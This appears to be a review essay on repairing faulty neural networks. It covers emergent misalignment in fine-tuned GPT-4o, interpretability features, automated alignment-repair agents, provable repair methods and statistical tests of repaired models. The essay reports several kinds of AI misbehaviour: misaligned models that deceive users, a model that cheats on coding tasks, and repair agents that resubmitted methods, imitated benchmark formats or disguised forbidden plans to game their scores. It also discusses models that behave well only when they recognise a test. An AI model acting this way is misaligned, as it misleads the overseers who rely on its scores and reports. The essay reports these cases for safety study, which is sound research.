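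Wang and colleagues measured misalignment with 44 prompts. Another model graded the answers and counted those that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. The researchers took the copy fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code, four examples at a time. After about 120 secure examples, or 2% of the number of insecure ones, the misalignment rate on this test was down to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), gives the rate as 0%.

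Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, lowering the rate to 0.5% after 35 steps, although the advice had nothing to do with code. But the model repaired this way remained more likely than the other repaired model to write insecure code, the habit that the original fine-tuning had taught. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the original subject may do more to reverse the damage, while training on another subject mainly keeps it from spreading. On a wider set of 179 prompts, all kinds of misbehaviour declined during repair, but some had not returned to their normal level after 180 steps.

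### What the features showed before and after

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation into a few features from a list of 2.1 million. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations. They trained the autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's original training, applied it to the model's activations before and after the bad fine-tuning, and looked for features that had become more active.

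One of these features responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona". The original GPT-4o gave malicious answers when steered towards this feature, and the misaligned copies gave fewer when steered away from it. The change in this feature alone distinguished every misaligned copy they examined from every aligned one.

Repair with health advice brought the misalignment rate almost to zero. The toxic persona feature, which best predicted misalignment, became less active but did not return to its original level. This supports the view that the repair suppressed part of the fault without removing it. The evidence would be stronger if a model repaired this way also became misaligned more easily than the original under the same bad training.

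The toxic persona feature can also become more active before any fault shows. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the feature became noticeably more active while the misalignment rate stayed at zero. With more bad data, the rate rose too. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the 44 prompts but misbehaved in other ways, such as deceiving users. A score of zero on one test therefore does not rule out an internal change that affects behavior elsewhere.

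OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examines features that became less active during bad fine-tuning. Many relate to giving advice or answering questions. The feature whose activity fell most is especially active at the start of ChatGPT's replies. Steering its activity back up reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned copy and kept incoherent answers below 1%.

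A repair could therefore restore good behaviour by weakening the features that drive the fault or by strengthening others that counteract it. Training on good health advice may have done some of each, which would explain why the toxic persona feature stayed elevated while the answers improved. An auditor who tracked only one of these features could misjudge how far the model had recovered.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four models with public weights. Bad fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those for safety and the assistant's identity. Steering single features brought misaligned models back to near-normal behaviour. It also caused misalignment in models that had never had the fault, in up to 62% of answers.

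That last result suggests that removing the fault should mean returning the model's representation of villains to its level of activity in the reference model. A model needs such a representation to write a villain's dialogue, and it existed before the bad fine-tuning, so deleting it would take the model further from its original state.

### How well does the reversal hold up?

Other experiments suggest that the speed of the repair depends on details of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples initially seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately. After the experimenters evened out a superficial difference in the training data without changing its meaning, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair. The rapid recovery may therefore have been partly a response to how the examples looked. If a model can go back and forth like this, good behaviour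 after one repair is weak evidence of how it will respond to the next round of training.

The fault is also less common across models than the first reports suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-source models. Models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. A developer who saved copies of the model during training could also go back to one from before the fault appeared.

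Part of the disagreement may come from the measurements. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points to evidence that the misalignment rate changes substantially when different graders or thresholds score the same answers. A repair that brings the rate to zero under one grader might therefore not do so under another for the same answers. A single rate also doesn't distinguish malice from a general loss of ability.

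Acting directly on the features does not guarantee a lasting repair either. The method in *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which blocks a chosen set of features during fine-tuning, prevented emergent misalignment over one pass through the data, but the misalignment came back when training continued. Freezing all the layers after the block did not prevent its return. Substituting the original model's activations in earlier layers reduced the misalignment far more than doing so in later ones.

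This was a hard test because the model kept training on data that encourages the fault. It still shows why watching a fixed list of features is risky. Fine-tuning can change what a feature represents, or produce the same behaviour through a different mechanism.

### Comparing the inside of two models

Because behaviour can look normal while something inside has changed, testers may also want to compare the activations of the repaired model with those of the reference model. The simplest approach is a similarity score. A common one is centred kernel alignment (CKA). The tester runs both models on the same inputs, subtracts the average activation from each, and puts the results in the rows of two matrices, X and Y. Then

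CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

A score of 1 means the two sets of activations have the same arrangement, differing at most by a rotation or in overall scale. A score of 0 means they have no linear relation.

Such a score can reveal a large disturbance but miss a small one that matters. Suppose the activations vary along two uncorrelated directions, with a variance of 100 along one and 1 along the other. The fault uses only the weaker direction, and a repair deletes that direction completely. CKA is then 100/√(100² + 1²), or 0.99995, almost the same as the score of 1 for a repair that changed nothing. Choosing inputs that trigger the fault helps only if they make the weaker direction vary more.

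Features give a more specific comparison. The autoencoder of Wang and colleagues learned its features from the original model only, so it may have no feature for something that fine-tuning created. They suggest that longer training may call for a crosscoder, which learns one set of features from both models. Each feature in a crosscoder has one direction for each model. If a feature's direction has almost no length in the repaired model, the repair may have removed that feature. But crosscoders are trained to reconstruct the activations with as few active features as possible, which can make a feature that both models share look as if it belonged to only one, so the tester still has to change the feature and see whether the behaviour changes.

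Narrow fine-tuning also leaves traces that testers can look for without knowing what the fault is. They run the models from before and after fine-tuning on the same text and check which features differ most on average. When Wang and colleagues did this using only examples from the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were among the top 100 of the 2.1 million. Once they knew which feature to check, its average activity on a single test prompt was enough to tell misaligned models from aligned ones. Ordinary prompts unrelated to the test worked less well.

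A trace shows that training has changed the model and hints at what the training was about. It does not show that a fault remains, because the repair also leaves traces. A missing trace may only mean that the tester used the wrong text or looked at the wrong layer.

### Have researchers found the right mechanism?

Showing that a repair removed the mechanism behind a fault also requires identifying that mechanism correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, examined the usual test for this. Researchers propose a circuit, a subset of the network's connections, and ablate the rest by replacing their signals. If the output stays close to the full model's, the circuit gets a high faithfulness score.

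Geng and colleagues tested whether, in pairs of equal-sized circuits, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score also matched the full model's answers more often on new inputs. They used circuits from four automated search methods on four language-model tasks, with replacement values taken from other inputs. Depending on the method, the higher-scoring circuit matched less often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. The error rate could be much higher with other replacements, and was 53.4% when signals were replaced with zeros in a separate test on deliberately altered circuits for comparing years.

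The likely reason is that the circuit normally works with signals from the rest of the network, and the test replaces those signals. One circuit may perform better with the replacements without being a better account of the intact model. Geng and colleagues selected 100 persistent errors and restored some of the original signals, which reversed the wrong preference in 96 cases.

However, many of the errors were small. Among altered circuits for the four language-model tasks, the median loss from choosing the worse circuit was one percentage point when the replacements came from other inputs. For a task with one answer per input, that is 3 answers out of 300. Geng and colleagues also judge which circuit is better by its answers, but different mechanisms can give the same answers. Their results are a good reason to distrust a high faithfulness score on its own, but they are not a direct test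 for the true mechanism.

Deleting a high-scoring circuit may therefore miss part of the fault, and finding the circuit intact may be weak evidence of whether the fault will return. A change in behaviour when a tester steers a feature or restores a signal is better evidence, but it shows only that the intervention was enough to affect the behaviour under the test conditions.

### Ten alignment failures and an automated repair process

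Most developers still judge repairs mainly by behaviour. A large recent example is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten kinds of fault in other models, including deception, obedience to hidden instructions in documents, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor.

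The agents worked to improve three to five benchmarks for each fault. For every benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that the repair closed:

(score after repair − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would close half of the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues combined the share of the gap closed on each benchmark using a geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares and takes the nth root. Shares of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.4, while their ordinary average is 0.57, and a benchmark with no improvement makes the score zero. This discourages repairs that fix only one form of the fault. In a separate experiment, methods developed on a single benchmark did not carry over to others.

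To check for side effects, Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. They rejected a method if the repaired model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original's. That rule catches large losses but can miss moderate ones. On a test with 400 questions, for instance, a drop from 60% to 51% would pass because the intervals overlap slightly.

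Chen and colleagues also checked whether the repairs worked beyond the benchmarks the agents had optimised. For every fault, the best-scoring method improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They then used Petri, a tool that holds conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and found improvements for almost every fault and conversation length. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that the repairs closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault.

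The agents sometimes tried to cheat. A monitoring model flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly for submitting the same method again in the hope of a luckier score. In others, the agents imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts, and none became a reported result, but they note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research may also contain systematic errors that neither humans nor other agents notice. Fixed benchmarks reduce the room for such errors, but someone still has to choose benchmarks that capture the fault.

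In the main experiments, the agents repaired one fault at a time. Because a repair for one fault can worsen another, Chen and colleagues later had Claude Sonnet 5 address all ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8. They rejected any method that made a fault significantly worse, or that made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests or to recognise that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test could behave well during it and keep the fault elsewhere. The best method used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

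The report first appeared on Anthropic's blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version drops "reliably" from the title and limits the claim to well-characterised failures. It also adds "largely" to the statement that the repairs preserve general ability. These corrections are sensible, because three ability tests cannot cover everything a repair might damage.

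All the measures of success concern outputs, so they cannot establish whether a repair removed a fault or suppressed it. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Their target models trained for only about half an hour, which may be too short to reveal a failure, since the block on misaligned features in *BLOCK-EM* held at first but failed when training went on for longer.

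## Can a repair be proved to change only what it should?

A benchmark checks a few hundred or a few thousand inputs, so a repaired model can pass it and still fail on an input nobody tried. For some small networks, developers can prove that a repair works on every input in a given range, even when the range contains infinitely many inputs. Researchers call this provable repair, but the proofs cover less than the name suggests, especially for inputs outside that range.

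### Stating the requirement

A proof needs an exact requirement, meaning a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) uses an example from aircraft collision avoidance. The network takes three numbers that describe another aircraft's position and heading, and scores five pieces of advice, from "strong left" to "strong right". One requirement is that "strong right" must score highest whenever the three numbers fall within the ranges that define the other aircraft as near and approaching from the left.

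A network f meets the requirement if f(x) lies in the acceptable set Y for every input x in the set X. If f fails, the repair problem is to find a changed network that meets the requirement and differs from f as little as possible. X is a finite list of inputs in pointwise repair and contains whole ranges of inputs in region repair.

A repair that changes a system "as little as possible" can mean one that makes the smallest change to its weights or to its outputs. Users notice only changes in the outputs, but changes in the weights are easier to measure, and several methods minimise those instead.

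### Why ReLU networks allow proofs

Most provable methods rely on the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a nonlinear function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). For any input, each unit is either on or off. While the same units stay on, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so a straight-line formula describes its output. The inputs that share one pattern of on and off units form a linear region.

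Here is a network with one input, x, between 0 and 4, and two hidden units:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 2)

When x is at most 2, only the first unit is on and the output is x. When x is above 2, both units are on and the output is x − (x − 2) = 2. The network has two linear regions. Suppose the developer requires an output of at most 1 on [0, 2]. The network breaks this requirement for every x above 1 in that interval.

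Within one linear region, a developer only has to check the corners to confirm that the output stays within a limit. If the outputs for inputs 0 and 2 are both at most 1, so is every output on the straight line between them. This check can fail when the range contains a bend. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the output must stay at or below 0.4 for inputs from 1.5 to 3. After the two end points were repaired, the outputs there were 0.35 and 0.4, but the output for input 2 was 0.532.

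### Searching for the smallest change to the weights

*Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) describes an early method that uses a verifier, a program that either proves that no input in a set breaks a requirement or returns one that does. A verifier normally searches over inputs while the weights stay fixed. This method instead fixes the faulty input and searches over changes to one layer's weights, checking whether any changes of at most δ produce the right output. Repeating the check with larger and smaller values of δ narrows down the smallest change that works.

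In their small example, two hidden units output 0 and 2 for the faulty input. The first label should win, but its score is 1 × 0 − 1 × 2 = −2, while the second label's is −1 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2. Only the weights that multiply the 2 affect the scores, and the smallest repair changes each of them by 1, from −1 and 1 to 0 and 0. Both labels then score 0. A least-change repair often only just meets the requirement, as here, and a rounding error could change the result, so a developer would do well to require a small margin.

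The same method can repair the two-unit network. If only the two output weights may change, the smallest repair lowers the first from 1 to 1/2. The output on [0, 2] becomes x/2, which is never above 1. Above 2, the output becomes x/2 − (x − 2) = 2 − x/2. At x = 4 this is 0, where the original output was 2. The repair is correct and provably the smallest possible change to the output weights, but it changes the network's output almost everywhere.

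Goldberger and colleagues found the same problem in a network that reads handwritten digits. They had trained it to give unusual answers to 100 secret images, a watermark that lets its maker recognise it, and looked for the smallest weight changes that removed those answers. When they minimised the largest change to any one weight, removing the unusual answer to one image lowered accuracy from 97% to 87% on average. Removing all 100 lowered it to 5.1%, worse than random guessing. When they minimised the sum of the changes instead, accuracy after one removal averaged 94% but fell to 56% in the worst case.

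### Fixing which units are on

A change to an early layer can switch later units on or off, and the output then no longer varies in a simple way with the weights. PRDNN, Sotoudeh and Thakur's 2021 method, avoids this by using two copies of the network, as Tao and colleagues describe. One copy stays unchanged and only determines which units are on. The other computes the values, and the repair changes one of its layers. For a given input, the repair can't change which units are on, so the output is a linear function of the repaired layer's weights. Finding the smallest repair then means minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

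The repaired network's output can jump, though. In an ordinary ReLU network, a unit switches off exactly when its value reaches zero, so the output changes continuously. In PRDNN, the unit still switches at the same inputs as before the repair, where its repaired value may no longer be zero.

PRDNN can also change the network's output on inputs that were not faulty. Fu and Li used it to repair 87 faulty linear regions of the collision-avoidance network, all with the other aircraft on the left. They then checked 79 regions with the aircraft on the right, where the network's advice had been correct. PRDNN repaired all 87, but when it changed the last layer, 66% of the 79 correct regions became incorrect, and overall accuracy fell from 97.9% to 70.5%. Changing the first hidden layer made none of the 79 incorrect, but accuracy still fell to 85.6%.

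Tao, Thakur and colleagues later developed APRNN, which needs no second copy. Its linear program includes added constraints that keep each unit either on or off throughout the range under repair. If the range contains a bend, APRNN first adjusts the weights to move the bend outside the range, then repairs the corners.

### A patch for one region

Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, keeps the original weights unchanged and adds a small network whose output is zero outside the faulty region and a narrow strip around it. The two-unit example shows how it works.

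The repair first needs a patch, a straight-line function p(x) = cx + d, to add to the output on [0, 2]. A linear program chooses c and d to make the largest change as small as possible while keeping the repaired output, x + p(x), at most 1. At x = 2 the output has to fall from 2 to at most 1, so the largest change is at least 1. The patch −x/2 reaches this minimum and gives x/2 on the region. Subtracting 1 across the region has the same largest change, so the best patch is not always unique.

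Used alone, this patch would also alter the outputs above 2. REASSURE therefore adds a support function, g, that equals 1 on the faulty region and falls in a straight line to 0 just outside it. Here it reaches 0 at 2 + 1/γ, where γ is a number that sets the steepness. The final patch is

h(x) = ReLU(p(x) + Kg(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + Kg(x) − K)

where K is the largest size that p(x) reaches over all permitted inputs, in this case 2. Where g is 1, the two K terms cancel and h equals p. Where g is 0, neither ReLU receives a positive number, so h is 0 and the old output returns.

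With γ = 10, the repaired output rises from 1 at x = 2 to its old value of 2 at about x = 2.051.

| Input | Original output | After halving the output weight | After adding the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.02 | 2 | 0.99 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The output now meets the requirement for every input in [0, 2] and is exactly the same as before for every input from about 2.051 upwards. This is a much stronger result than either kind of weight change offers.

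But the repair also halved the outputs for inputs between 0 and 1, which already met the requirement. REASSURE limits the largest change within the region, but it is not designed to preserve the outputs there that were already acceptable. Outputs for inputs just above 2 changed as well. Some change there is unavoidable in any network whose output has no jumps, because the output must be at most 1 at x = 2 and return to 2 at larger inputs.

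A larger γ makes this strip narrower but steeper. With γ = 1,000, the strip ends at about 2.0005. An error of 0.0005 in measuring x can then change the output by 1, so the repair would have created a new weakness beside the old fault.

Fu and Li prove that the patch leaves any region that does not touch the faulty one unchanged, and that it does not make a correct neighbouring region incorrect. Both results require γ to be large enough, and Fu and Li leave how large to future work. "Correct" means only that a region meets the stated requirement. The example has no requirement for inputs above 2, so the second result does not protect those outputs.

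### A lookup table does as well

In Fu and Li's tests, REASSURE had very few side effects. It removed all 100 watermarks from Goldberger and colleagues' network, while accuracy stayed at 96.8%. When it repaired the 87 faulty collision-avoidance regions, accuracy dropped by only 0.1 points.

On another network for handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 98.0% to 98.1%, 98.2%, 98.5% and 99.0% after REASSURE repaired 10, 20, 50 and 100 misread images. Fu and Li took these images from the same 10,000-image test set they used to measure accuracy, so correcting 100 of them adds one percentage point by itself. The gains match the number of repaired images so closely that they show no sign of improvement on other images.

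Tao and colleagues repaired several digit-reading networks on 100 images with artificial fog, then tested them on 9,000 other foggy images. For comparison, they included a lookup table that stores the 100 images with their correct answers and overrides the network whenever one of them appears. The figures below are for their largest network, which has nine layers with up to 200 units each.

| Method | Accuracy lost on ordinary digits | Accuracy gained on other foggy digits | Repair time |
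|---|---|---|---|
| APRNN | 1.38 points | 24.69 points | 372 seconds |
| PRDNN | 3.92 points | 6.55 points | 15 seconds |
| REASSURE | 0 | 0 | 15,356 seconds |
| Lookup table | 0 | 0 | Under 1 second |

REASSURE took over four hours to match the lookup table's results. In principle it does more, because it repairs every input in the same linear region as a faulty image. But a deep network divides the possible images into an enormous number of regions, and apparently none of the other foggy images shared one with a repaired image. APRNN's repair also corrected many of the other foggy images, but it introduced some errors on ordinary digits. A repair that generalises must affect inputs that nobody listed, so a developer who wants one cannot also have a proof that it leaves all unlisted inputs alone.

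REASSURE's patches can also add many parameters. Fu and Li report about 66 new parameters per region for the collision-avoidance network, which had around 3,000, so patching 87 regions nearly triples its size. Patches for image networks are far larger, because each has to describe a region with 784 input dimensions. When Tao and colleagues repaired 500 regions of a network with 150,210 parameters, it grew to 318 million parameters and took a minute to process one image. Fu and Li suggest attaching the patch to a late layer instead. When they did this for a version of the image classifier AlexNet with about 60 million parameters, each patch added about 500,000. After 50 repairs, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3%, compared with a fall to 68.9% with PRDNN. But a patch on a late layer is local only in that layer's activations, so the guarantee about distant inputs no longer holds.

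Tao and colleagues also dispute the claim that REASSURE always finds a correct repair. Suppose the two-unit network must output 0.5 at x = 0.5, 1 at x = 1 and 0.5 at x = 1.5. All three points lie in the same linear region, but no straight line passes through all three. According to Tao and colleagues, the REASSURE software returns an incorrect network in such cases instead of reporting a failure. Their own method competes with REASSURE, but the geometry supports their objection, since REASSURE adds only one straight-line patch per region.

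### Repairs that may never finish

The methods described so far need the faulty inputs or regions in advance. When a developer knows only the requirement, a common approach is to alternate between verification and repair. A verifier finds a counterexample, an input that breaks the requirement. The developer makes the smallest change that fixes all the counterexamples found so far, then runs the verifier again. If the verifier eventually finds none, the network provably meets the requirement.

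Goldberger and colleagues tried this on a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They stopped the run after several days, while the verifier was still checking the third repair. The network no longer made some of its original errors, but they had no proof that it met the requirement.

More computing time would not always help. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) show this in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* with a model that has one adjustable number, θ, and outputs θ − x. The output must not be negative for any x from 0 to 1, and θ should be as close to zero as possible, so the right answer is θ = 1. If θ starts at 0, the verifier might return the counterexample x = 1/6, and the repair sets θ to 1/6. The verifier might then return 1/4, then 3/10, and so on, in ever smaller steps. Every repair fixes a genuine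 counterexample, but the process never ends and θ never reaches 1/2.

A verifier that returned the worst counterexample, x = 1, would have finished the repair in one step. Boetius and colleagues prove that repair using the worst counterexample always ends for linear models and single neurons, given suitable requirements. They also construct networks with an unlimited range of inputs for which it may never end. They could not settle the question for ordinary networks with a limited range of inputs, the case developers care about most.

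The theoretical problem did little harm in the experiments. On the larger networks, for digits and ACAS Xu, repair was usually faster when the verifier returned the first counterexample it found, because finding the worst one took longer than the extra rounds of repair.

### Covering every input

One way to avoid an endless search is to divide the whole range of inputs into pieces in advance. Tao and colleagues did this for an ACAS Xu network with 13,350 parameters and five inputs. They split the inputs covered by its five safety requirements into 27,600 pieces and used APRNN to repair the network on all of them in 102 seconds. The repaired network provably meets all five requirements.

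A proof that covers only part of the input range leaves room for new faults elsewhere. In another experiment on the same network, Tao and colleagues repaired 24 small boxes of inputs. They then checked about 284 million points outside the repair where the original network had met the safety requirements. The repaired network violated the requirements at 0.60% of these points, or about 1.7 million. The repair also fixed all 169,625 of the other faulty points they checked, so it may well have been worthwhile. Even the proof for all 27,600 pieces covers only the five safety requirements, so the repaired network could still give different advice from the original wherever those requirements allow more than one answer.

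Dividing the input space gets harder as the number of dimensions grows. A box in five dimensions has 32 corners, and one in 16 dimensions has 65,536. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that APRNN needed over 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory for a repair in 16 dimensions.

ProRepair changes the early layers of a network instead of the last few. The preimage of the right output is the set of activations that the later layers would turn into that output. Its exact shape is too complicated to compute, so ProRepair first approximates part of it with a simple box. It then adjusts the early layers until the faulty inputs produce activations closer to the box, leaving the later layers unchanged.

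A verifier then checks the result using bounds instead of corners. For example, if the input z to a ReLU unit lies between −1 and 1, its output lies between 0 and the line (z + 1)/2. The line is easy to calculate with but can overestimate the output. At z = 0 it gives 0.5, while the true output is 0. Such errors can make a correct repair fail the check. To reduce them, ProRepair splits the range of inputs and repairs each part separately. A split that separated negative from positive values of z would remove the error in this example.

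Ma and colleagues report that ProRepair fixed all 36 cases in a test on safety requirements, while the best earlier method fixed 8. It also worked in spaces with 18 times as many dimensions. The developers ran these tests themselves, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the earlier limits came partly from the methods and not only from the problem.

### Repair by trial and error

Many repair tools from software engineering offer no proof. They look for weights that contribute more to failing inputs than to passing ones, then try changing them. Arachne, for example, uses gradients, which estimate how much a small change to each weight would affect the error. It then repeatedly combines candidate changes and keeps the combinations that score better. CARE chooses neurons by their estimated causal influence on the fault. DISTRREP searches for a separate fix for each type of mistake,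 then merges the fixes according to how dangerous the mistakes are.

Such a search can score a candidate only on the inputs it has, so it may choose a change that does harm elsewhere. You et al. measure this harm by counting negative flips, which are answers that the repair turns from right to wrong, as a share of the items that the original model answered correctly. If a model answers 9,000 of 10,000 items correctly, and a repair corrects 500 errors but introduces 200, accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, and the share of broken answers is 200/9,000, or 2.2%. They treat this as a separate property because earlier studies had found that repairs can introduce many such errors.

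You et al. compared 16 methods and found that those that retrain the whole model corrected the most errors, followed by those that adjust selected neurons and then those that work on a layer. The last group had only two methods, one of which was REASSURE. It may have ranked last because the study counted corrections on new inputs, where a method that fixes exactly the inputs it receives should do badly. You et al. also found that the methods worked less well as models became more complex.

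You et al. collected 36 methods but excluded 19 because they could not obtain, reproduce or adapt them. They also cite interviews in which practitioners said they avoided such tools because they doubted the published results and feared the tools would damage other properties.

### Why language models are different

Size is one obstacle to provable repair of a language model. Ma and colleagues put the limit at networks of hundreds of neurons for verifiers that always reach a definite answer, and around 100,000 neurons for those that rely on bounds. Attention is another obstacle, because it multiplies activations by one another, so a transformer does not divide into linear regions even if its MLPs use ReLU.

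Better verifiers might overcome both obstacles, but somebody would still have to write the requirement. This is easy for a single prompt. "Rome" must score higher than every other token after "The Eiffel Tower is in". But the developer wants the same answer for every wording of the question, and nobody can list them all. Ranges of numbers, which worked for aircraft, don't help here. Any position between two possible positions of an aircraft is also possible, but a point halfway between the vectors for two words usually corresponds to no word. Another wording of the same question may also be far from the original in vector space.

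The other half of the requirement, that everything else should stay the same, is partly easier to write. The developer doesn't need to know the right answer to every other prompt, because the old model can serve as the reference. The requirement can simply be that the old and repaired models' probabilities differ by no more than an equivalence margin. The difficulty is deciding which prompts count as "everything else", since some other answers should change with the edit, as with the 1998 basketball award.

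A developer can avoid the question by limiting the repair to an exact list of prompts. Software could check each prompt against the list and use an adapter only when it finds a match. Every other prompt would run on the old weights, which an engineer could confirm by reading a few lines of ordinary code. But this is another lookup table, so it fails when a user rephrases a listed prompt. GRACE had a similar problem. It left unrelated answers unchanged but rarely gave the new answer.

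## How do you test that a repaired model performs as before?

Nobody can yet prove that a repaired language model behaves as before on every prompt the repair wasn't meant to affect, so developers run the old and new versions on a sample of prompts and compare the results. Most compare two accuracy scores, which is weak evidence that behavior hasn't changed. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 test items correctly. After a repair, 60 answers change from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right. The score is still 60%, but 12% of the outcomes differ.

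Standard statistics offers better tests than this. The order of the steps matters, because some decisions guard against wishful thinking only if the tester makes them before seeing any results.

### Fix the reference model

The reference model for a repair is normally the version in use just before it, while a restored model is compared with the saved earlier copy. As after a rollback, matching weights are not enough, so the tester should also keep the number format, system prompt, sampling settings and serving software the same. If another language model grades the answers, it has to stay the same too.

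In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compared Llama-3.3 70B with quantized copies, which store numbers with fewer bits. One copy scored 17.7% where the original scored 57.2%. The same copy lost much less in a spot check with different serving software, so they suspect a bug in the first software. Without the second check, a tester would have blamed the copy's weights.

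A model that goes through many repairs needs to be compared with an older version as well as the most recent one. Ten repairs could each lower accuracy by half a point and pass a test that allows a one-point drop from the previous version, yet together lower it by five points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) similarly warns that its results put a limit on a single effect but not on the slow build-up of smaller ones.

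### Measure how much the reference differs from itself

Even at a temperature of zero, where a language model always picks the most probable next token, the same prompt often gets different answers. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct twice on 25,282 test items with the same command, and 1.3% of the items changed between right and wrong. When they changed the hardware, the number of processors or the serving software but kept the weights, 2.4% to 2.8% changed. Overall accuracy hardly changed in any of these runs.

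The rounding errors that can change answers after a rollback also contribute here, because the order of the additions can vary between two identical requests. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives the explanation for this variation that He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab proposed. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its arithmetic routines may split up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The computation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but users don't control which batch their request joins. Willison (2025) quotes their post as naming varying server load as the main cause.

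According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's community forum, the laboratory ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different completions. After it rewrote the routines so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 completions were identical, but they took longer to generate. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this approach to the serving program SGLang. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares several serving programs in controlled experiments and finds that the choice of program can change a model's output even with the same weights and settings.

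Models that reason at length vary much more, because one different token early on can change the rest of the reasoning. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the same models on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In one example, a run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on.

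The effect on scores can be large. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 combinations was 9.15 points on a set of 30 contest problems and 1.04 points on a set of 500 problems. Using 32-bit arithmetic instead of bf16 eliminated the variation on the contest problems. A developer who ran the contest problems once before a repair and once after it, on different machines, could easily see a nine-point drop that the repair didn't cause.

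Yuan and colleagues recommend either averaging several runs with random sampling or using 32-bit arithmetic for a single run at temperature zero. A tester should also run the reference model several times and measure the share of items that flip between runs. Only a higher share of flips between the reference and repaired models is evidence that the repair changed anything.

### Set the margin before seeing the results

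The tester next decides how large a difference from the reference model to tolerate. This limit depends on how the model will be used and can't be derived from statistics. A loss of two points may be fine for a chatbot that suggests recipes but not for a system that reads scans. It helps to give a reason for the chosen limit. For example, *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale because this is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and smaller than typical differences between human annotators.

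Testers who choose the margin after seeing the results can always pick one wide enough for the model to pass. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ten pairs of model designs by their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Widening the margin from 0.02 to 0.03 raises the number of pairs that count as equivalent from five to all ten.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* calculates its margins from the data and notes that they rule out larger effects but do not establish equivalence. One comparison had only 33 items and could rule out only effects above 0.427 standard deviations, so the paper treats it as inconclusive.

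### Run both versions on the same items

Both versions should answer the same items, because the uncertainty then depends only on the items where they disagree. Call the number of items that turn from right to wrong b, the number that turn from wrong to right c, and the total N. The change in accuracy is (c − b)/N, and its standard error is

SE = √[ ( (b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)² ) / N ]

With b = c = 60 and N = 1,000, the standard error is √(0.12/1,000), or 1.1 points. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from −1.8 to +1.8 points.

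The usual equivalence test is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST). One test is used to rule out a loss as large as the margin, and the other to rule out a gain that large. Each is run at the 5% significance level, and both succeed exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The example therefore supports equivalence within 2 points, but not within 1.

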